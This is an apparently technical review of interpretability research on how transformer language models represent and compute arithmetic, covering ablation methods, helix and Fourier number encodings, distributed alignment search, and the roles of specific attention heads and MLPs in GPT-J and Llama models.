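Ablating a head can also have a large effect even when the head contributes little. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried. Spoofing happens when the replacement value makes later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or puts them in a state that never occurred in training.

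Zeroing is especially prone to spoofing. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results. Ahmad and colleagues make the problem measurable by placing any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on a prompt and on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the original. The original value gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0 and the partner's value gives −1. For example, an invented neuron might have a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2, so zeroing the neuron gives λ = −2. This pushes the model towards "false" harder than the false statement itself would, rather than just removing the signal.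 For the false statement, zeroing gives λ = 2, which strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

Li and Janson reduce spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No constant, including zero, contains information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zeroing must come from spoofing. They tested all the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as replacing the output with its mean, and 18% as much as replacing it with a randomly resampled output. The median component probably matters little to such a narrow task, so spoofing may account for a smaller share of the damage in heads that do matter.

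The value that replaces a head's output also affects which heads look important. Li and Janson compared the head ranking from each replacement with the one obtained by patching from a closely matched prompt with different names. The correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the best constant.

Some researchers still prefer zeroing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) zeroes heads to test what happens when a group is completely off, because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary tests. That is a reasonable question, but the result doesn't measure how much information the heads carried.

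Repeating an ablation with the mean takes one more run per head and prompt, plus the runs to compute the means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main tests this way. Finding the best constant takes more compute, because each component needs its own short training run.

Researchers can also measure the damage on ordinary text. When *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed a large group of heads from GPT-Neo, the model lost 108.5% of its benefit from repeated sequences. Its loss on natural text also rose by 4.8 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 120. The ablation had therefore damaged much more than the model's ability to use repetition. Something similar may have happened when Bair and colleagues zeroed L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing that head's output with its average would help to show how much of the 81-point fall in maths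 accuracy came from the use of zeros.

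## Number geometry and whether the model computes with it

Removing a head can show that a model depends on what the head writes, but it doesn't show how the model encodes that information. Models encode numbers partly as positions on circles. Finding these circles in a head's output doesn't show that the head calculates with them, because a head that only copied a number would also write them.

### Numbers as points on circles

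A Fourier feature encodes a number as a position on a circle with a fixed period $T$. The number $a$ is at the point $(\cos(2\pi a/T), \sin(2\pi a/T))$, so adding $T$ to $a$ leads once around the circle and back to the same point.

On the circle with $T = 10$, the number 27 lies 2.7 turns from zero. Whole turns don't change its position, so it sits at 0.7 of a turn, or 252 degrees. The numbers 7, 17 and 37 share that point, so this circle gives the last digit. On the circle with $T = 2$, the number 27 lies 13.5 turns from zero, so it sits at half a turn, with all the other odd numbers.

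| Period | Angle of 27 | Cosine | Sine | Numbers at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | All odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on |
| 10 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 7, 17, 37 and so on |
| 100 | 97.2° | −0.13 | 0.99 | 127, 227 and so on |

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into repeating components, had strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. They also found a straight-line component: for numbers below 100, the direction in which the activations vary most tracks the size of the number. Together, these parts form what they call a generalized helix:

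$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{T}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

$B(a)$ is a row of nine entries, one for the line and two for each of the four circles, and the raised $T$ turns it into a column. The matrix $C$, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fit by linear regression, maps those nine values into the model's residual stream. With a single circle, the formula traces a helix, like a spring.

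### Whether GPT-J uses the helix

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted helix into the model in place of the real activation. For example, to test the helix for 27, they would run GPT-J on "64+15=", replace the residual stream at "64" with the helix version of 27, and measure how far the logit for 42 (27 + 15) rises. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared it with the rise from patching in the real activation. They also used the activation's principal components, the directions of greatest variation, as a comparison. The table gives the result at the best layer for each method.

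| Task | Full activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

On addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the full activation. The circles alone score 6.83, so the straight line contributes little. A polynomial in $a$ scores only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order has no causal effect, so the result can't be explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix directions from the stream hurts addition about as much as removing the entire activation.

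The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses information from the helix to add. But the patches were at the operand's own position, before any head had moved the number to the "=" sign, so they don't show what any particular head does.

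### What a head can calculate with circles

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 15 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds this way, using the Clock algorithm. After heads copy the operands to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits.

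The main evidence in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" is that helix(a + b) models the residual stream at the last position well. At some layers, patching in this nine-parameter fit works better than patching in 27 principal components. The paper calls this compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm, but it mostly shows how GPT-J represents the answer. If GPT-J reached 42 by combining many rules of thumb, as Nikankin and colleagues believe, it might still represent 42 as a helix because that is how it encodes numbers.

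Trigonometry also limits what a head can do here. Adding the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of two operands requires

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Each term on the right multiplies a value computed from one operand by a value computed from the other. Once its attention weights are set, a head only adds linearly transformed vectors from different tokens, so it can't produce those products. Its output-value matrices could rotate a circle by a fixed angle. For example, rotating the circle with period 10 by 36 degrees would add one to the last digit. But the matrices can't rotate the point for 27 by an angle that depends on the other operand, 15.

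A head whose output has circles for both 27 and 15 may only be copying them. If its output has a circle for 42, an earlier component probably did the addition. The exception is a head that calculates through its attention weights, because the score for each pair of positions multiplies a query by a key.

### Similar spectra, different information

A peak in the Fourier spectrum doesn't guarantee that a number's remainder can be read from the circle. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and in older sets of word vectors such as GloVe. They even found the peaks in counts of how often each number occurs in training text, which involve no model.

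They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and fitted linear probes to the number embeddings to predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, scored at chance on both, even though it had a larger Fourier peak at period 10 than the transformer.

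A peak shows that the average embedding of numbers ending in 7 differs from the average for numbers ending in 6 or 8. A linear probe also needs the numbers within each group to lie close together. Fu and colleagues make this precise with the ratio

$$\max_v \frac{v^{T} S_B\, v}{v^{T} S_W\, v}$$

where $S_B$ measures the scatter between the groups' averages, $S_W$ measures the scatter within the groups, and $v$ is a direction in the embedding space. The peak guarantees only that $S_B$ isn't zero. In the LSTM, the ratio was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer, because the scatter within the groups buried the periodic signal.

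Their proof splits each number into its last digit $r$ and the rest $m$, so that 27 has $r = 7$ and $m = 2$, and gives it the one-dimensional embedding $Ar + Bm$. The size of the peak depends only on $A$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 gets a value between 7 and 7.1, and a probe can easily identify the group. With $A = B = 1$, the peak is the same size, but 27, 36 and 45 all get the value 9, so no probe can recover their last digits.

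Fu and colleagues also retrained the transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequency of each number the same. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Evidently, how often each number occurs is enough to produce the peaks, but the probe can read remainders only if the model has learned from the contexts in which numbers appear.

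They studied token embeddings rather than head outputs, but the mathematics applies to any set of vectors. Someone who finds a period-10 peak in a head's output still needs to check whether the last digit can be read from it. The result doesn't undermine the evidence for the helix in GPT-J, since Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching test doesn't rely on the spectrum. Fu and colleagues also report nearly perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 in pretrained models of up to 671 billion parameters.

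### How Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle of twelve, with August opposite February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when asked "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 (for August) in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than turning the circle halfway around.

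The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't add months by rotating around a circle, since rotation would be no harder across the end of the year than within it. When Feucht and colleagues asked about offsets of up to 24 months, the model was always right if the answer was in the same year, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the count passed December.

Their main method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. Unlike ordinary activation patching, DAS replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a few directions, and it learns those directions by training. The researcher begins with a causal model, a diagram of the variables that the network might use. Here the variables are the starting month, the offset and the answer. To look for the starting month, the procedure is as follows:

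1. Take an original prompt, such as "two months after April", and a second prompt, such as "six months after October".
2. Work out the answer if only the starting month changed. Two months after October is December.
3. Run the original prompt, but replace the part of the residual stream that lies in $k$ chosen directions with the corresponding part from the second prompt.
4. Adjust the directions, leaving the model's own weights alone, until the model answers December as often as possible.

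If $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the streams on the original and second prompts, and the columns of $R$ are the $k$ directions, the patched stream is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o)$$

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new prompt pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. The researcher also has to choose $k$, the number of directions. Feucht and colleagues tried every value up to 8 or 16, while a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns $k$ as well.

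Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=", using 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing. At the last position of the prompt, the best results came on either side of the MLP in layer 18:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
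| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points, which suggests that this MLP computes the answer from the two inputs. This interpretation fits ordinary sums less well, because DAS could not cleanly separate the two operands even before the MLP.

The heads seem only to move the offset and the starting value to the last position. Patching whole activations showed that the offset arrives at around layer 15. The starting value arrives later, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that a head in layer 18 copies it there, just before the MLP in the same layer uses it.

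Probes found the circle of months at the month's own position throughout the model. At the last position, the probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP in layer 18 had combined the inputs.

#### Patching between months and sums

If the model answers questions about months by ordinary addition, its intermediate result should also work in an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching the answer directions from questions such as "six months after August" into unrelated sums. In over 60% of cases across the months task, the model then gave either the predicted total or that total plus 100, which in this example means 14 (6 + 8) or 114. It never named a month. The researchers suggest that the extra 100 appears because questions about months never require the model to represent the hundreds digit.

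The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, although both totals lead to September. A circle of twelve would put both at the same point, so rotation doesn't easily explain this result. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching still produced the correct total (here 30) 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

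Patching in the other direction also worked. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. To predict the weekday results, however, they had to assume that Monday counts as 5 in the patching experiments but that Saturday counts as 0 when they steered the model. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

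#### Steering the circles and finding the neurons

Feucht and colleagues next trained probes on ordinary sums to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in layer 18. They used the probes' directions to steer the model on the other tasks. For "four months after March", the total is 7, which stands for July. To make the model answer June instead, they set the angle on each relevant circle to the angle for 6.

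This usually moved the answer to the target, but only when they also enlarged the circles to ten times their normal radius. Even then it largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues say the need for such a large radius suggests that the features alone may not override later computation. This makes the steering weaker evidence than the patching between tasks, which inserts values that the model itself produced.

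To see how the MLP forms the total, they looked for neurons in layer 18 that write mainly into the answer directions found by DAS. On ordinary sums, 28 neurons passed their threshold, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. They tested these neurons by setting them to zero, and then by setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero instead. The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover offsets of up to one full cycle:

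| Task | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in the MLP zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to all four tasks. The tasks don't all share the full set, since only 16 of the neurons passed the same threshold for months and 15 for weekdays. Those that didn't pass have long periods, which matter little for small totals. The researchers chose the threshold by eye, and they think it excluded some neurons with long periods, because most of the extra errors in the bottom row came from sums with two large operands.

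Each neuron's activity rises and falls with one of the six periods as the total increases, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Adding angles requires multiplication, which Llama's MLPs can also do because each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. In one neuron with period 5, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two readings in roughly this way. On ordinary sums, both readings of every neuron respond to both operands.

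Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and only questions that count forwards, and they don't explain how the model turns 14 into February. Still, their results give a clear reason not to infer calculation from geometry. The model represents the months on a circle that is easy to decode, but it does the addition on other circles, in an MLP.

### How patching a direction can mislead

DAS searches for directions that change the answer when patched, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed without finding anything the model uses. A patch along a direction needs two things to work. The activation along that direction must differ between the two prompts, and changing it must be able to affect the output. The illusion arises when a direction gets each property from a different source:

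$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected part differs between the prompts, but it doesn't affect any later component. The dormant part could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers read only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, so this component doesn't affect the answer on either prompt. Patching the diagonal direction from A into B adds (1, 1) to B's activation and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch has created a signal in the second number that was absent on both prompts. This change could be mistaken for evidence that the diagonal direction carries the relevant information. One way to detect the problem is to patch the entire activation, which gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

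Makelov and colleagues found a real example of this illusion in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John. DAS found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect the illusion to be common inside MLPs because MLPs have more neurons than output dimensions. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons but write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. They think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and they used DAS to find a direction there that passed further tests of its role in the model.

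By the same reasoning, a single head is a safer place to search than an MLP. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix maps 64 numbers to 768, so this step normally loses no information, though later components may not use what the head writes.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They show that it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so applying it strictly would mean rejecting explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated DAS, but they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

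Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a representation. Makelov and colleagues point out that an illusory direction can equally well be described as two directions that both carry the feature but normally cancel each other's effects. One could then say the component does represent the feature. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. A pair that always cancels would also not explain how the model gets its answer.

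The illusion probably doesn't explain the results on months. Feucht and colleagues applied DAS to the residual stream and started the search from directions that vary a lot between prompts, whereas a dormant direction varies little. Directions learned separately on months and on sums also worked together in the predicted way, and zeroing the neurons that write to them made the model's answers worse.

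### Heads that compare two counts

Some heads compute with number geometry as well as carry it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the total to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

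The model has to count the characters because it receives only tokens. After the first layer, a linear probe predicts the count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Even so, the average residual stream vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions.

Two interventions show that the model uses this curve. Removing its directions did much more damage when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

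The comparison between the count and the line's width takes place in attention heads. A head's query-key matrices rotate the curve for one quantity so that it lines up with the curve for the other at a particular offset. With a single circle in place of the real curve, the attention score would behave like

$$\text{score} \propto \cos\left(\frac{2\pi\,(i + r - w)}{T}\right)$$

where $i$ is the number of characters so far, $w$ is the width and $r$ is an offset built into the head. The score is highest when $w - i = r$. A head with $r = 8$ would therefore respond most strongly in the example above, where 8 characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left, which the model then compares with the length of the next word.

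This is effectively subtraction, and a head can do it because the dot product of a query and a key provides the multiplication that the output-value matrices can't. Gurnee and colleagues also constructed sequences of characters, which they call visual illusions, that hijack particular attention mechanisms and disrupt how the model tracks position. An attention pattern can evidently be part of a calculation, not just a way to select which number to copy.

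The study covers one closed model and one task, and attempts to repeat it on open models have had mixed results. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found features that respond to particular ranges of positions, as in Claude, but the automatic labels for those features often did not reflect their role in counting. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which includes Llama-3.1-8B, reports a result contrary to Anthropic's.

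Work on much smaller models suggests another way attention can contribute to arithmetic. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, mainly 165. They grouped the possible answers by the largest factor each shares with 165, and found that attention moves information into different low-dimensional spaces for different groups. They propose that the model first identifies the group and then picks the answer within it. However, a network trained only on one multiplication table may have little in common with a language model.

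### Heads that align or rotate the answer

Attention heads can also change the geometry of the answer itself. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention*, studied prompts that contain eight labelled examples followed by a new item to label. To answer, a model has to recognize which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and then choose the right one. Yang and colleagues call these steps task recognition and task learning, and they score each head for both:

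$$\text{TR}(h) = \lVert P\,\text{head}_h \rVert \qquad \text{TL}(h) = \frac{\text{average of } \text{head}_h\cdot(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert P\,\text{head}_h \rVert}$$

$P$ projects the head's output onto the space spanned by the labels' columns of the unembedding matrix, and $u$ is one of those columns. The average is over the incorrect labels.

For example, suppose two labels have perpendicular columns of length 1. One head adds 3.0 to the correct label's logit and 2.0 to the wrong label's. Another adds 0.5 to the correct label's logit and subtracts 0.5 from the wrong label's. Both widen the gap between the two logits by 1.0. The first head has a recognition score of 3.61 and a learning score of 0.28, because it mostly promotes labels in general. The second has a recognition score of 0.71 and a learning score of 1.41, because it mostly separates the two labels.

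In Llama-3-8B, averaged over seven datasets, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top task-learning heads reduced that share by about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. Yang and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The task-recognition outputs moved the stream towards the space of labels, while the task-learning outputs rotated it towards the correct label within that space.

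The geometric result partly follows from the method, since Yang and colleagues chose the heads by how their outputs lie relative to the labels. Their tests with altered prompts provide more independent evidence. When they scrambled the letters in the example texts so that the model could no longer learn how texts match labels, removing the task-learning heads had almost no effect, but removing the task-recognition heads still greatly reduced performance. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, removing the original task-recognition heads had much less effect.

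Rotating the residual stream towards the correct label is also different from the rotation that adds two numbers. Adding any vector to the stream can change its direction, so a head could turn it towards 158 by copying an answer that an earlier MLP had calculated. The datasets were mostly text classification, such as judging film reviews, where there are only a handful of labels. A sum has hundreds of possible answers, so the division between recognizing and choosing may not carry over to arithmetic.

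## Which heads carry operands and which write the answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted the important heads of GPT-J into those that move the operands to the end of the prompt and those that write the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar set of operand-moving heads in Llama-3-8B. Both teams conclude that MLPs do the adding. The best evidence for heads that do arithmetic themselves comes from harder prompts, such as sums with long carries and lists of examples from which the model has to infer what to add.

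### Sorting the heads of GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in total. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched each head at the last position, ranked the heads by total effect, and then patched the top heads together. Patching the top 17 had 80% of the effect of patching all 448. They kept the top 20, which had 83.9%.

They expected these heads to have one of two jobs. An operand-moving head should write the helices for the operands $a$ and $b$ and act through later components. An answer-writing head should write the helix for $a+b$ and act directly on the logits. Each head gets a score for each job:

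$$c_{a,b} = \left(1 - \frac{DE}{TE}\right)\frac{\text{helix}(a,b)}{\text{helix}(a,b,a+b)} \qquad c_{a+b} = \frac{DE}{TE}\cdot\frac{\text{helix}(a+b)}{\text{helix}(a,b,a+b)}$$

$DE$ and $TE$ are the head's direct and total effects. The term helix(a,b) is the total effect that remains when the head's real output is replaced with a fit that uses only the operands' helices. The other helix terms are defined the same way, but with different fits. Each score multiplies a measure of how the head acts by a measure of what it writes.

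As an invented example, suppose that patching a head raises the correct answer's logit by 0.50, of which 0.10 is direct. The fit with all three helices reproduces 0.40 of the rise, the fit with the operands alone reproduces 0.36, and the fit with the sum alone reproduces 0.08. The scores are

$$c_{a,b} = (1 - 0.2)\times\frac{0.36}{0.40} = 0.72 \qquad c_{a+b} = 0.2\times\frac{0.08}{0.40} = 0.04$$

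so this is an operand-moving head, with a confidence of 0.72 (the larger of the two scores).

Kantamneni and Tegmark ranked the 20 heads by confidence, labelled the least certain cases "mixed", and assigned each of the others the job with the higher score. To decide how many to label mixed, they restricted each head to its job. Operand-moving heads could write only the operands' helices, and answer-writing heads only the sum's helix. The answer-writing heads' output could reach only the logits. With four mixed heads, the restricted set had almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs.

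| Type | Heads | Layers | Attend mainly to | Act mainly through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand-moving | 11 | 9 to 14, with two exceptions in 16 and 18 | The operands | Later MLPs |
| Mixed | 4 | 15 to 18 | The operands and the last position | Later MLPs |
| Answer-writing | 5 | 24 to 26, with one exception in 19 | The last position | The logits |

The number of mixed heads is chosen rather than measured. With no mixed heads, the restricted set still had 70% of the effect. The losses also compound (80% of 83.9% is about 67%), so the sorted heads account for roughly two thirds of the effect of patching all the heads together.

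The scores rely on the direct effect being a share of the total effect, between 0 and 1. This fails for a head whose direct effect hurts the answer but whose indirect effect helps it. If the total effect is 0.20 and the direct effect is −0.10, the first factor of $c_{a,b}$ is 1.5, and the "confidence" can exceed 1. The fits also overlap, because the straight-line part of the sum's helix is the operands' lines added together, so a fit with only the operands can reproduce it. Only the circles can distinguish a head that writes the sum, such as 42, from one that writes the operands, 27 and 15.

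Answer-writing heads attend to the last position, where the MLPs have already put the sum, so they don't necessarily compute the answer themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the inputs of one such head, L24H10, and found that it relied mostly on earlier MLPs. It reads the finished sum and writes it in a form that raises the correct answer's logit.

That leaves the mixed heads as the only candidates for adding. One of them, L18H10, takes input from both operand-moving heads and MLPs, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it may help create the helix for the sum. But a mixed head could also write all three helices without adding anything. They believe MLPs 14 to 18 build the sum, so a head in layer 15 or later can copy a partial result from the last position and the operands from their own positions.

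### The three heads that every operator shares

To find the important parts of Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues scored each swap by what it did to two answers. In the swap from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =", the original answer $r$ is 158 and the other answer $r'$ is 38. The score is

$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

where $P$ is a probability before the swap and $P^*$ is the same probability after it. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the probability of 158 falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and that of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.003. The first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the score is 1.5. The tiny rise in 38 counts for more than the halving of 158, which is a strange property for a measure of importance. However, Nikankin and colleagues found much the same top components when they used logits instead, so the ranking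 doesn't seem to depend on it.

They searched with 100 prompts per operator and tested the resulting circuits on another 100. Every circuit includes all the MLPs, plus these heads:

| Operator | Heads | Faithfulness | Heads other than L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 6 | 0.97 | L5H3, L5H31, L14H12 |
| − | 6 | 0.98 | L13H21, L13H22, L14H12 |
| × | 20 | 0.90 | 17 others, including L13H21, L13H22 and L14H12 |
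| ÷ | 6 | 0.96 | L5H31, L15H14, L18H16 |

The four circuits together use 22 different heads, about 2% of the model's 1,024. All of these heads except L5H3 and L5H31 are in the multiplication circuit.

All four circuits contain the heads that attend to the first operand (L16H21), the second operand (L15H13) and the operator (L2H2). These three stand out partly because Nikankin and colleagues replaced each head outside the circuit with its average output over arithmetic prompts with all four operators. A head that only signals that a number should come next would still do so after this replacement, so it would not need to be in the circuit.

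Nikankin and colleagues report that the circuit still worked when they blocked attention in earlier layers into the positions these heads read from, though they give no figures. The test is most informative for L15H13, which could otherwise have picked up information about 226 and the minus sign at the position of "68". In a bare prompt, only the start marker comes before the first operand, so L16H21 could not have picked up information about the rest of the problem there. L2H2 is in the third layer, so heads in only two earlier layers could have added anything at the operator. The test shows that information about each head's own token is enough for the circuit to work, but the heads may copy more than that. L15H13, for example, might also copy traces of 226 that the circuit doesn't need.

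Copying the first operand may consist of several smaller operations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention in Llama-3.1-8B into many small units and identifies a family that activates on prompts such as "36 + 62 =". Each unit fetches certain operands according to several unrelated rules of thumb. The paper calls these units arithmetic-specific because they activate during simple arithmetic, which is a much weaker requirement than showing that removing them harms arithmetic more than other tasks.

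### After which layer attention stops mattering

If heads only deliver the operands, the model should no longer need attention after some point. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, looked for that point in Llama-3-8B with prompts such as "Calculate: 226+68 = ", where the answer is a single token between 200 and 999.

Yan's first test copies the residual stream after a given layer from one prompt into a run on another prompt, at either the last position or all the others. If the model then gives the first prompt's sum, the copied positions contain what it needs for the answer. The second zeroes the output of every attention layer from a given layer onwards.

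| Intervention | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last position | Any of 0 to 16 | Never transfers the sum |
| Copy the last position | Any of 17 to 32 | Always transfers the sum |
| Copy all other positions | Any of 0 to 16 | Transfers about 99% of sums |
| Copy all other positions | Any of 17 to 32 | Transfers almost none |
| Zero all attention | 17 to 32 | Accuracy about 0% |
| Zero all attention | 18 to 32 | Accuracy at least 99.9% |

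The switch is very sharp, but the paper is inconsistent about where it happens. According to the text, accuracy is almost unchanged when the ablation starts at layer 17, but the results table lists about 0% for that case. The copying test supports the table. If the other positions still control the answer after layer 16, attention in a later layer must still bring information from them, so zeroing everything from layer 17 onwards should make the answer wrong.

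The layer numbering is also ambiguous. Yan's description of the method counts layers from 1 to 32, but the appendix stops at 31, which suggests counting from zero. This matters for L16H21 because Nikankin and colleagues count from zero, which puts that head in the 17th layer. The table's ranges run to 32, so if they are right, the table counts from one and implies that the 17th layer is the last one whose attention the model needs. If the text counts from zero, it implies the same thing and agrees with the table.

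This is the most likely reading, and it fits the other evidence. L16H21 is in the last layer that has heads in Nikankin and colleagues' addition circuit, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that on bare additions, the last position mostly needs to take in the operands only at layers 15 and 16. But Yan didn't test individual heads. If the text is correct and counts layers from one, the boundary comes one layer before L16H21, so that head would be unnecessary on these prompts.

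Llama-3-8B can add without any attention in its last 15 layers, so it doesn't need late answer-writing heads like those in GPT-J. It may still have some, because removing a head that only makes the right answer more probable wouldn't change accuracy.

Yan tested only addition, and the boundary may also be later for other operators. The multiplication circuit includes five heads in layers after L16H21's (L17H24, L17H26, L18H16, L20H2 and L22H1), and the division circuit includes one of them, L18H16.

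After the boundary, the MLPs at the last position have to finish the answer. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on every layer and position, and only those at the last position from layer 16 onwards could predict the answer accurately. Yan could also edit single digits of the answer there. To change 423 to 453, Yan subtracted a direction for a tens digit of 2 from the residual stream and added a direction for a tens digit of 5. Directions learned from answers with one hundreds digit largely failed on answers with another, but they worked after Yan rotated them with a learned transformation. Random rotations didn't help. The edits also worked with two other wordings of the prompt, but much less well with a third.

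### A clock or a bag of heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLPs use the Clock algorithm to add the operands' angles. Nikankin and colleagues think the MLPs instead combine many rules of thumb, a "bag of heuristics" carried out by single neurons. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180.

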